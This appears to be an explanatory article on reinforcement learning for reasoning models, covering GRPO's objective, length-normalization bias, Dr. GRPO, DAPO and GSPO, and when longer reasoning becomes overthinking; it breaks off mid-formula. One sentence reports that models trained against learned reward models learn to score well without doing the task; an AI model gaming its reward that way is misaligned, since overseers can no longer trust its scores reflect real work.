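# Why reasoning models think longer under reinforcement learning, and when that is overthinking

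## How reinforcement learning trains a model to reason

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it gives an answer. Developers usually make one by training an existing language model further with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, and each round of training makes the kind of attempt that succeeded more likely. The best-known case with a published recipe is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025. As training continues, the written working often gets longer. Researchers disagree about why, and about how much of the added text contributes to the answer.

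### Tokens, policies and rollouts

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, short strings that are often a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A program randomly picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, developers adjust the model's parameters over trillions of tokens of existing text so that it predicts the next token well. The resulting base model continues whatever text it is given, so if the input is a question, it may continue with an answer or with more of the question.

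In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions and measured how often each model answered at all. The base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero answered least often when given only the question, and more often when a template presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models answered every time without a template, so Liu and colleagues suspected that the pretraining text of the mathematics versions contained questions followed by their answers. Many attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result start from Qwen2.5, so experiments that begin with a "base model" do not all have the same starting point.

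DeepSeek's template also requires the model to write its reasoning first, between two markers, and then its answer. The text between the markers is called the chain of thought, or reasoning trace. Writing it can help because the model computes each new token from all the text before it, so each written step becomes input to later ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026), a survey of research on how these models work, cites evidence that a reasoning model computes about as deeply at each token as the base model it came from. This suggests that a model does more computation on a problem mainly by writing more.

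In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing the next action in a given situation. Here the policy is the language model, the situation is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. A response ends when the model produces an end token or reaches a length limit. Each response sampled during training is called a rollout, and its response length is the number of tokens in it, most of which belong to the reasoning trace.

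The last ingredient is the reward, a number that scores a rollout. Developers of chat assistants commonly take it from a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences between pairs of answers. Mathematics and code allow a simpler option, a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) used a program that returned 1 if the model's final answer matched a reference answer and 0 otherwise. They checked code with hidden tests and answers to science questions against the correct multiple-choice option. They left out mathematical proofs because these are hard to check automatically, and avoided reward models for reasoning tasks because models trained at large scale tend to learn to score well on them without doing the task. A second reward, with the same weight, went to responses that put their reasoning between the markers.

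### One training step

An algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses these scores to update the model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO with scores from a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* kept the algorithm but replaced the reward model with automatic checks.

In each training step, the current model writes a group of responses to each question. The program samples tokens at random, so the responses differ, and usually some are right and others wrong. The checker then scores every response. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions per step, 512 in all.

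Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each correct response a score of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. This score, called the advantage, measures how much better or worse a response did than the average of its group. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token, given the text before it, in responses with a positive advantage and lower it in responses with a negative advantage. The updated model then writes new groups of responses, and the process repeats.

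The advantage depends on how the other attempts went. If 12 of the 16 had been correct, a correct response would have earned only +0.58 and a wrong one −1.73. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a share *p* of correct responses, a correct response earns √((1−*p*)/*p*) and a wrong one −√(*p*/(1−*p*)), so a correct response changes the model much more when correct responses are rare than when they are common. If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, each reward equals the average and the advantages are zero. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), describes the common remedy of dropping such questions from the batch and sampling others.

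### The objective in full

What the training procedure maximizes, in the form that *DeepSeekMath* gave it, is

$$
J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_1+\dots+J_G}{G}\right],\qquad
J_i=\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta\,D_{i,t}\Big)
$$

$$
\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},\qquad
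\rho_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})}
$$

Here θ are the model's parameters, *q* is the question, *G* is the number of responses in the group, and *o<sub>i</sub>* is the *i*-th response, which has *L<sub>i</sub>* tokens and reward *R<sub>i</sub>* and contributes *J<sub>i</sub>* to the total. 𝔼 is the average over questions and sampled groups.

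The ratio ρ is the probability the model now gives a token divided by the probability it gave that token when it wrote the response. It starts at 1 and moves as the parameters change. The objective multiplies ρ by the advantage, so training tends to raise the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lower that of tokens with a negative one. The clip and the minimum limit how much these changes can improve the objective. With ε at 0.2, for example, raising the probability of a token in a good response by more than 20 per cent brings no further gain.

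*D*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model, usually an earlier copy, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that drift. Many later recipes omit this term. Liu and colleagues explain that it mainly served to keep the model's output close to the kind of text that a learned reward model scores accurately, which isn't a concern when the reward comes from an automatic check.

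The remaining factor, 1/*L<sub>i</sub>*, is the length normalization. It averages the terms over the tokens of a response, so a 500-token response and a 5,000-token response have equal weight in the group, and each token in the longer one has a tenth of the weight of a token in the shorter one. *DeepSeek-R1* writes the objective at the level of whole responses, without this division. Wang and colleagues report that some later models, including Mistral's Magistral, divide by the total number of tokens in the group instead, and that other methods do not divide at all.

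The clipping comes from an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which was standard for training on human preferences. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) proposed clipping because maximizing the ratio times the advantage without some limit leads to excessively large updates. PPO differs from GRPO mainly in how it calculates the advantage. It trains a value model, usually similar in size to the policy, to predict the remaining reward from a partly written response, and uses those predictions to give each token its own advantage. DeepSeek-AI argue that this prediction is especially hard with long reasoning, since the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. GRPO uses the group average as its baseline instead of a value model. In DeepSeek-AI's comparison on a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting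 and nearly as well after careful tuning. They also point out that PPO applies its drift penalty to each token, so the penalty adds up over a long response and may hold length down.

### What the reward leaves out

When GRPO uses a basic correctness reward, a right answer scores 1 whether the response takes 300 tokens or 9,000. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage. If a response reaches the right answer at token 2,000 and spends another 3,000 tokens checking it, the update therefore raises the probability of the checking as well as the solution. The update lowers the probability of every token in a wrong response, even if the first half was sound.

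Over many groups these errors partly cancel, but a habit still becomes more common if it appears more often in right responses than in wrong ones to the same question, whether or not it helped. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that in a GRPO run on a small Qwen model, the model went back over its answer more often in successful responses than in unsuccessful ones to the same prompts. GRPO would reinforce that habit even if the answer had already been right.

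During this kind of training, the model's average response tends to get longer, although length itself is not rewarded. Users then pay more and wait longer for answers. The trend also matters for the common practice of treating longer reasoning as a sign of greater ability.

Longer responses take more time and computation because the model produces tokens one after another, each requiring another pass through the network. A response ten times as long keeps the user waiting and the hardware occupied for roughly ten times as long. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-Length Shift*, measured a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of R1. It averaged about 13,000 tokens per response on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard school competition. On MATH-500, an easier set where it was already right 92 per cent of the time, it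 still averaged about 4,000. Long responses also add to the computation needed for training. With 512 responses per step and a cap of 32,768 tokens each, a single early step of R1-Zero's training could require generating up to 16.8 million tokens.

Responses tend to lengthen during training, but in some runs they shorten. *Re²* (2026) reports steady lengthening under DAPO, a variant of GRPO that handles length normalization differently, and attributes it to more self-reflection, error correction and switching of strategy. But *GRPO-VPS* (2026) found that responses lengthened in Google's Gemma models and shortened in Qwen's mathematics models. It attributes the difference to longer attempts succeeding more often for Gemma, while the Qwen models started out repetitive and learned to drop the repetition. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026),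 plain GRPO drove response length almost to zero because the model could earn the reward with terse answers and no reasoning. Hu and colleagues describe runs in which outputs first shrink and later lengthen. A correctness reward therefore does not increase length by itself, and an explanation of the growth must also account for the starting models and tasks where length falls.

### Overthinking and underthinking

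A hard problem may need long reasoning, so a long response is not necessarily overthought. Overthinking means continuing to reason when the extra tokens do not improve the answer, or make it worse. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) lists redundant reflections, repeated verification and needlessly detailed derivations as typical forms. Underthinking means stopping, or abandoning a promising approach, before the model has worked it through. Both can occur in one response. Hu and colleagues describe traces that propose many candidate solutions without following the promising ones far enough. They call this overthinking because the trace is long, but by the definitions here, the individual approaches are underthought.

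Token count is therefore a poor test of overthinking. *Know When to Stop* (2026) objects that methods relying on it penalize legitimate complex reasoning along with the waste. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* divides a response more precisely, at the earliest point from which a checker could extract the verified answer. Tokens before that point may have been necessary, and tokens after it are candidates for waste. But finding that point requires knowing the correct answer, which a model working on a new problem does not. A check that changed nothing this time might also have caught an error on another attempt.

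Researchers have offered three explanations for why responses grow longer, and more than one could apply in the same training run. DeepSeek-AI see the added reasoning as useful computation. In their account, the model learns to reflect, check and try alternatives because doing so leads to more correct answers. Liu and colleagues attribute part of the growth to the loss function, which divides by response length and so reduces the penalty on long wrong answers. Wu and colleagues argue that habits that help on hard problems, such as pausing to verify, spread to easy problems the model could already solve.

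## The view that longer reasoning is useful computation

According to DeepSeek-AI, responses get longer during training because longer responses solve more problems. Checking an intermediate result or trying a second method takes tokens, so the average response grows as training makes these steps more common.

### The training record of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The main evidence comes from R1-Zero's training run. The developers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, and trained it for 10,400 steps with rewards only for correctness and format. They skipped the usual supervised stage, in which a model learns to imitate written solutions. In *DeepSeek-R1* they explain that human-written solutions often leave out reflection and verification, so imitating them might keep a model from discovering either one.

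During the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent with a single response per problem. Taking the most frequent answer from several responses to each problem raised it to 86.7 per cent. Average response length on the training problems rose steadily over the same steps. On MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5, accuracy on levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there. Level 4 rose from about 78 to 95 per cent, and level 5 from about 55 to 90. Most of the later improvement therefore came on the harder problems, where extra working ought to help.

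Length and performance rising together over 10,400 steps doesn't show that one caused the other, since any two quantities that grow during training will correlate. A change made partway through the run comes closer to a test. DeepSeek-AI capped each response at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the cap. Length and performance both jumped at that point, and DeepSeek-AI attributes the jump to the change. This suggests that the old cap had limited the model's performance and that the model used some of the extra length. But this was a single run, with no parallel run that kept the old cap.

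In the version *Nature* published in September 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues) describes the increase in reasoning length as "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That description is fair for the steady climb but less so for the jump, which followed a decision by the developers.

DeepSeek-AI also counted words that suggest reflection in the model's responses. Three experts chose ten such words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and their count rose five- to sevenfold over training. The list includes "but" and "however", which are common in any argument, and if the count is a total per response, part of the rise comes from the responses being longer. The word "wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after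 step 8,000, around when the cap doubled.

The best-known evidence is a passage that DeepSeek-AI calls an "aha moment". An intermediate version of the model had to find the sum of the real solutions of √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, where *a* is greater than 1. It squared both sides, rearranged, squared again and arrived at a fourth-degree equation. Some lines later it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started over from the original equation. DeepSeek-AI presents this as a model learning to rethink without being taught to.

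Going back was sensible on this problem because squaring an equation can introduce false solutions. Here the fourth-degree equation has four real roots, and only one satisfies the original. But the printed passage gives no final answer. It ends soon after the restart, when the model has redone the first squaring and is considering the second, so it doesn't show whether reconsidering corrected anything.

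### Why writing more can add computing power

Theory gives a good reason to expect longer responses to help. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer works on the output of the one below. A model with 60 layers can therefore perform something like 60 steps that each depend on the previous one before it chooses its next token. That limit is the same whether the problem is 3 + 4 or an olympiad problem.

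Suppose a question gives a starting number and a rule, such as "triple it, add 1 and keep the last two digits", and asks for the result after 500 applications. If each layer can apply the rule once and there is no shortcut, a model with fewer than 500 layers can't finish in one pass. If it writes down each result, the next pass can start from there, and the model can complete all 500 applications. In general, a model with *L* layers that writes *T* tokens can perform up to about *T* × *L* dependent steps, compared with *L* for an immediate answer.

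Writing also makes search possible. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 30 per cent chance of success, the attempts are independent, and the model can identify a correct attempt. It then solves the problem 66 per cent of the time with three attempts and 97 per cent with ten. A model that can't tell a correct attempt from a wrong one gains nothing from the extra attempts, so the value of reflection depends on how well the model checks its own work.

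Both arguments are about what extra tokens make possible, but neither shows that the extra tokens in a given response achieve it. For example, a model that repeats the same derivation uses more tokens without advancing the calculation.

*How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) goes further and derives a point beyond which more steps do harm. It treats answering a question as classification, in which the model picks one of *N* plausible answers. It argues that the error grows as *N*<sup>2/*d*</sup>, where *d* is roughly the number of independent ways in which the inputs vary. Two effects combine to give the exponent. With more options, the training data contain fewer examples of each, so a new case lies further from the nearest known one. The options also crowd together, so the model has to switch from one to another over a shorter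 distance.

A chain of thought replaces the one large choice with a series of small ones. If step *k* has *m<sub>k</sub>* plausible continuations and every chain leads to a different answer, then the numbers of continuations multiply to *N*, while the errors of the steps at worst add up:

$$
E_{\text{direct}} = c\,D^{-1/d}\,N^{2/d},\qquad
E_{\text{chain}} \le c\,D^{-1/d}\sum_{k=1}^{n} m_k^{2/d},\qquad
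N=\prod_{k=1}^{n} m_k
$$

Here *D* is the amount of training data and *c* is a constant. Adding usually gives a much smaller result than multiplying, which is the benefit of reasoning. For a fixed *N*, the sum is smallest when every step has the same number of options, *m* = *e*<sup>*d*/2</sup>, so the best number of steps is 2 ln *N* / *d*.

With *d* = 3, the value that Nadgir and colleagues use for illustration, and a million possible answers, the formulas give the following errors, leaving out the factor that all rows share:

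| Steps | Options at each step | Relative error (upper bound for chains) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct answer) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 3 | 100 | 65 |
| 6 | 10 | 28 |
| 9 | about 4.6 | 25 |
| 20 | 2 | 32 |

Nearly all the gain comes from the first few steps. After nine steps the bound rises again, because the chance of error each new step adds outweighs the benefit of making the other steps simpler. On a small task, reasoning can hurt from the start. With four possible answers, the direct error is 2.5, while the bound for two yes-or-no steps is 3.2.

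The result therefore supports DeepSeek-AI's view only up to a certain length. Nadgir and colleagues add that the largest possible gain depends on the size of the task and on *d*, and they conclude that a long trace doesn't necessarily mean the problem is difficult.

It is less clear how far this theoretical model can be relied on. Its result depends heavily on *d*. If *d* is 20 instead of 3, a million answers give an error of 3.98 directly and a bound of 3.99 in two steps, so splitting the task no longer helps. The model also assumes that every chain leads to a different answer. This excludes a second derivation that confirms the first, which is the kind of text whose value is in dispute. As evidence that real models behave as the theory requires, the paper reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-32B was far less uncertain about each next token in 4,407 worked solutions to school arithmetic problems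 than when it had to give the answer at once. But people had written those solutions. The measurement supports the claim that good intermediate steps make each choice easier, but it doesn't show whether the thousands of tokens in a reinforcement-learned trace consist of such steps.

### Reflection before any reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues found self-reflection in nearly all of the six base models they tested, which is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning teaches models to reflect. They gave the models 500 mathematics questions and counted self-reflections by combining a keyword search with the judgement of another language model. Earlier studies had suggested that the base models used in open reproductions of R1-Zero already reflect. Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1-Zero was actually trained from, and found that it does too.

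In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3-Base was answering a question about Pascal's triangle when it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. So a model with no reinforcement learning could interrupt itself, start again and get a step right.

DeepSeek-AI partly concede the point. They write that the pretraining text for DeepSeek-V3-Base contained a large amount of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of reasoning. It also included web pages with answers generated by OpenAI's models, which they say they did not add on purpose. In their account, this text lets the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and reinforcement learning then identifies the good ones and makes them more likely.

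This is stronger evidence against calling reflection "emergent" than against calling it useful computation, since a habit that comes from pretraining can still become more common because it works. The second result from Liu and colleagues is more relevant to whether reflection helps. R1-Zero reflected more often than the base model on the same questions, but more reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Even this is hard to interpret, because a model probably reflects more on problems that are hard for it, so reflective responses could be wrong more often even if each reflection helped. A proper test has to compare the answer before and after the reflection, or compare attempts at the same problem.

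The released model, DeepSeek-R1, is even weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning discovers on its own, because DeepSeek-AI trained it on thousands of example traces first. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. DeepSeek-AI then used these examples to prompt another model to rewrite more traces the same way, and people checked the output. DeepSeek-AI chose this style because users find first-person reasoning more engaging, and it cautions that R1's vivid reasoning style mostly reflects the company's own engineering.

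### Gains in skill without longer responses

Another test of the view is whether models can improve without writing more. *LORE* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that judges whether products on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, match customers' searches. It was trained first on example reasoning from a larger model and then by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, output length fell overall and then levelled off while performance continued to improve. After the first stage alone, the model correctly classified 88.7 per cent of query–product pairs as relevant or irrelevant, and the finished model classified 93.3 per cent correctly.

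Lu and colleagues conclude that long reasoning can accompany improvement without being necessary for it. They explain that mathematics and code usually need long step-by-step working, whereas a model judging a product has to identify what the customer wants, read the product's attributes and apply the shop's rules, after which further text adds nothing.

The starting point matters here too, because the model had first learned to reason by imitating a larger model, and this initially made it worse. A version trained only on the correct labels scored 92.9 per cent, about four points more than the version that imitated the reasoning. Lu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate when the model has to build on its own text instead of the larger model's. The same build-up of errors makes long chains counterproductive in the analysis by Nadgir and colleagues. Reinforcement learning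 may have shortened the responses by removing steps that the model could not carry out reliably. The finished model beat the version without reasoning by only 0.4 points on ordinary searches, but on rare and difficult ones it scored 71.5 per cent against 67.1, so the remaining reasoning did help where the judgement was hard.

In other experiments, by Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), reasoning nearly disappeared. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, they wanted a reward for questions whose answers no program can check, such as requests for a proof. The model writes its chain of thought, then the training program appends a reference answer and calculates the probability the model assigns to it. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. They use the logarithm because the probability of reproducing a long text word for word is close to zero after any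 chain of thought, so the raw probability can't distinguish a helpful chain from a useless one.

They tried this on two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. On a task of predicting written proofs, the average chain of thought shrank from 474 tokens to 9 in the Llama model and from 226 to 5 in the Qwen model. On Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the chains ended at 14 and 17 tokens. These figures include formatting markers, and an empty chain counts as 5 tokens, so almost no reasoning was left. The models predicted the reference answers about as well as models trained directly on those answers without reasoning.

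Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the start of the collapse to the untrained models. For a given question, longer chains went with a lower probability of the reference answer, so the reward favoured short chains from the first step. The researchers tried to keep the chains long, either by penalising chains below a minimum length or by holding the model closer to its starting state. Both measures preserved the length but made the results worse. The researchers say they have no complete explanation, and note that a related method eventually did better than direct training when others trained with it for about ten times longer.

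One of their suggestions, that the model may reason internally while it works through a long answer, fits the theory of serial computation. A proof is also a series of written steps, so a separate chain of thought before it may add little. The reward also measured only how well the model predicted each word of a reference text, given the correct words before it, and a model can become good at that without being able to find a proof. I would therefore not read the collapse as evidence that reasoning is useless for proofs. It does show that reinforcement learning will remove a chain of thought almost entirely when the reward does not favour keeping it.

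### How far the need for length depends on the task

On the useful-computation view, reasoning grows longer only where the extra work helps, so a model that judges products should write less than one that solves competition problems. DeepSeek-AI reports that R1 uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones, although it acknowledges that R1 still overthinks some simpler questions. For R1's later supervised training, DeepSeek-AI assembled data consisting mostly of correct responses from a partly trained version of the model. These examples averaged about 7,400 tokens for code, 6,100 for mathematics and 2,700 for logic problems.

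In this form the view is more plausible but harder to refute, because a shorter response can always mean that the task needed less computation. It can be tested by keeping the task the same and changing something else. Before turning to their new reward, Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same two small models with an ordinary correctness reward on two sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy here is the share of problems solved when the model always picks its most probable next token.

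| Model | Problem set | Accuracy before and after | Average chain of thought before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | MATH | 17% → 43% | 327 → 321 tokens |
| Llama 3B | DeepScaleR | 10% → 29% | 355 → 295 tokens |
| Qwen 3B | MATH | 21% → 56% | 222 → 452 tokens |
| Qwen 3B | DeepScaleR | 14% → 38% | 218 → 454 tokens |

Every run more than doubled the model's accuracy. The Qwen model's responses also roughly doubled in length, while the Llama model's stayed about the same length on one set and got shorter on the other. Both models had the same problems and reward, so the task can't explain the difference. The Llama model improved without using more tokens. Some of the gain may have come from simple changes, such as giving the answer in the form the checker expects, since a model that starts at 17 per cent accuracy can have easy improvements available.

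The table also offers some evidence that longer reasoning helps. The Qwen model wrote more and improved more on both sets, by 35 points against the other model's 26 on MATH and by 24 against about 18 on DeepScaleR. It also began with shorter reasoning, so it may have had more to gain from writing out its steps. Because the two models differ in pretraining and much else, this comparison can't settle whether the extra tokens produced the larger gain.

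The experiments are also small compared with the case they are meant to test. A 3-billion-parameter model that goes from 220 tokens to 450 is still writing out a single solution, while R1-Zero wrote thousands of tokens on much harder problems. The results rule out the strong claim that a model has to write more to get better, but not the weaker claim that some of the added text is necessary on hard problems. Even if some of R1-Zero's growth in length was useful, the rise in accuracy doesn't show how much. Some of the growth may instead have come from GRPO's length normalization, since Liu and colleagues report that removing that normalization kept wrong answers from getting progressively longer.

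## The view that the loss function inflates length

Liu and colleagues argue that GRPO's length normalization makes long wrong answers hard to train away, because it weakens the penalty on each of their tokens. Wrong answers could therefore grow longer over many training steps even if the added reasoning never helped. Liu and colleagues don't deny that models may also gain something from reasoning for longer.

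### How dividing by length changes the target

At the start of a training step the ratio ρ is 1 and the clip has no effect. Leaving out the drift penalty, GRPO then changes the parameters in the direction

$$
g=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat{A}_i}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,\,o_{i,<t})\right]
$$

The inner sum is the direction that makes the whole of response *i* more probable, and GRPO weights it by *Â<sub>i</sub>*/*L<sub>i</sub>*. Dividing the loss by length therefore gives the same update as leaving the loss undivided and using *Â<sub>i</sub>*/*L<sub>i</sub>* as the advantage.

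Suppose a group has four responses. Two are correct, with 100 and 400 tokens, and two are wrong, with 100 and 1,000 tokens. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is +1 for each correct response and −1 for each wrong one.

| Response | Tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, long | 400 | +1 | +0.0025 |
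| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

Training encourages each token of the short right answer four times as strongly as each token of the long one. It discourages each token of the long wrong answer a tenth as strongly as each token of the short one. The same weights apply to the end token, which determines the response's length, so training discourages stopping at token 100 with a wrong answer much more strongly than stopping at token 1,000 with one.

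The problem comes from combining division by length with subtraction of the mean. A reinforcement-learning algorithm can normally subtract any constant from its rewards without changing the average update, because the probabilities of all possible responses must add up to 1 and so cannot all rise or fall together. GRPO subtracts the group mean and then divides by length, so it in effect subtracts a hundredth of the mean from a 100-token response and a thousandth from a 1,000-token one. Because this amount varies with length, it no longer averages out, and the remainder favours long responses.

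This pull towards longer responses competes with a pull towards shorter ones among correct answers, so the derivation doesn't show whether the average response will get longer or shorter.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Liu and colleagues find that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards introduces a second bias. When rewards are 1 or 0, the standard deviation is √(*p*(1−*p*)), where *p* is the share of correct responses. It is largest when half the responses are correct and close to zero when nearly all are correct or nearly all are wrong. Dividing by a small number makes the advantages larger, so very easy and very hard questions gain influence.

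The table shows the effect for groups of 16. A question's influence here is the sum of the absolute values of its advantages, as a percentage of the same sum for an evenly split question.

| Correct out of 16 | Standard deviation | Influence without the division | Influence with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 23% | 48% |
| 4 | 0.43 | 75% | 87% |
| 8 | 0.50 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 0.24 | 23% | 48% |

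The division roughly doubles the relative influence of a question that the model solves or fails only once in 16 attempts. Other uses of reinforcement learning also normalize advantages, but usually across a whole batch, which doesn't change the relative influence of each question.

The bias does not affect questions whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, because these have no influence under either rule. Such questions are common. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9 per cent of the problems in one set and 27.1 per cent in the other produced both correct and wrong answers.

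This second bias multiplies every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it has no direct connection with length. It could still matter indirectly if hard questions draw longer responses, because giving those questions more influence makes training work more on long responses.

### Dr. GRPO

Liu and colleagues propose removing both terms, a method they call Dr. GRPO. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group mean. The code divides by a fixed number, such as the maximum response length in tokens, instead of each response's own length. They show that this recovers an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward. The group mean includes the response's own reward, but this only scales the advantages by a fixed factor (15/16 for a group of 16), which a slightly higher learning rate offsets.

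To test the change, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B on problems from MATH with each loss. Response length rose with the reward in both runs, but under GRPO it kept rising after the reward began to level off, while under Dr. GRPO it grew much less. On five sets of test problems, wrong answers were also substantially shorter after training with Dr. GRPO. This matches the derivation, in which the problem arises in long wrong answers.

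They saw the same difference with Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. GRPO raised both accuracy and length, which many researchers read as the emergence of long reasoning. With Dr. GRPO, much of the lengthening disappeared. Liu and colleagues warn that someone who saw only the GRPO run could have concluded that Llama models also learn to reason at length after extra pretraining on mathematics.

Removing the terms didn't appear to reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, with answers capped at 3,000 tokens. It solved 43.3 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems, against 26.7 per cent for SimpleRL-Zero, an earlier model of the same size. But the AIME has only 30 problems, so the difference is five problems, and on MATH-500 the Dr. GRPO model scored 80.0 per cent and SimpleRL-Zero 78.2. The two projects also differed in more than the loss, so the comparison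 shows only that a model can do well without the length division.

The bias also appears in implementations of PPO. The published PPO formula should be free of it, because it adds up the terms for all tokens without dividing by length. But Liu and colleagues checked five open-source codebases that train language models with PPO (TRL, OpenRLHF, verl, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero) and found the division in all of them. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training text fills a context of the same length. The teams behind two of these codebases had reported that responses grew longer under PPO. Because their code shared GRPO's bias, those results are not independent confirmation that length grows whatever the algorithm.

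### Dividing by the group's tokens

DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, keeps the standard deviation and changes only the length division. It divides by the total number of tokens in the group:

$$
J_{\text{DAPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L_1+\dots+L_G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right]
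$$

This amounts to dividing every response by the average length of its group. In the example above the average is 400 tokens, so every token in a right answer gets +0.0025 and every token in a wrong one gets −0.0025. The 1,000-token failure therefore has ten times the total weight of the 100-token failure, whereas under GRPO their total weights were equal.

In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) compared the two losses on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They measured the average length of right answers minus that of wrong ones, divided by the overall average. The figure was strongly negative under GRPO, so wrong answers were much longer than right ones. It was also strongly negative under DRPO, which has a different objective but averages over each response's tokens in the same way. Nohara and colleagues conclude that both methods do too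 little to suppress long wrong answers.

GRPO and DRPO were also unstable on this base model, though both trained smoothly on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. Nohara and colleagues attribute the difference to how much response lengths vary within a group. The standard deviation of the lengths of responses to the same question was 1.10 times their average for the base model and 0.45 times for the other model, which already reasoned at length. When one response has 50 tokens and another has 5,000, dividing by length gives each token in the shorter response a hundred times the weight of each token in the longer one. A few short responses can then dominate an update, so dividing by length can itself make training unstable on base models.

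DAPO's default settings carry a different risk. The model writes responses to 512 questions and then trains on them 32 questions at a time, so the later updates use responses written by an earlier version of the model. In trial runs with these settings, response length and test accuracy both fell during training. When Nohara and colleagues generated and trained on 64 questions at a time, so that every update used fresh responses, training was stable and length rose throughout. This required more frequent sampling, which is the slow part of this kind of training.

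Dr. GRPO's main drawback is that its update size is less predictable. Liu and colleagues mention only that different constants give gradients of different sizes, which would normally mean adjusting the learning rate. But updates may also get larger as responses lengthen, because with a constant divisor a 3,000-token response has ten times the total weight of a 300-token one. DAPO avoids this because its divisor grows with response length.

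### GSPO, where the bias shortens responses

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) is a 2025 variant designed to make training more stable, particularly for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their sub-networks. The ratios that GRPO calculates for single tokens can vary a lot, so GSPO uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$
s_i=\exp\left(\frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\log\rho_{i,t}\right),\qquad
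J_{\text{GSPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\big(s_i\hat{A}_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(s_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right]
$$

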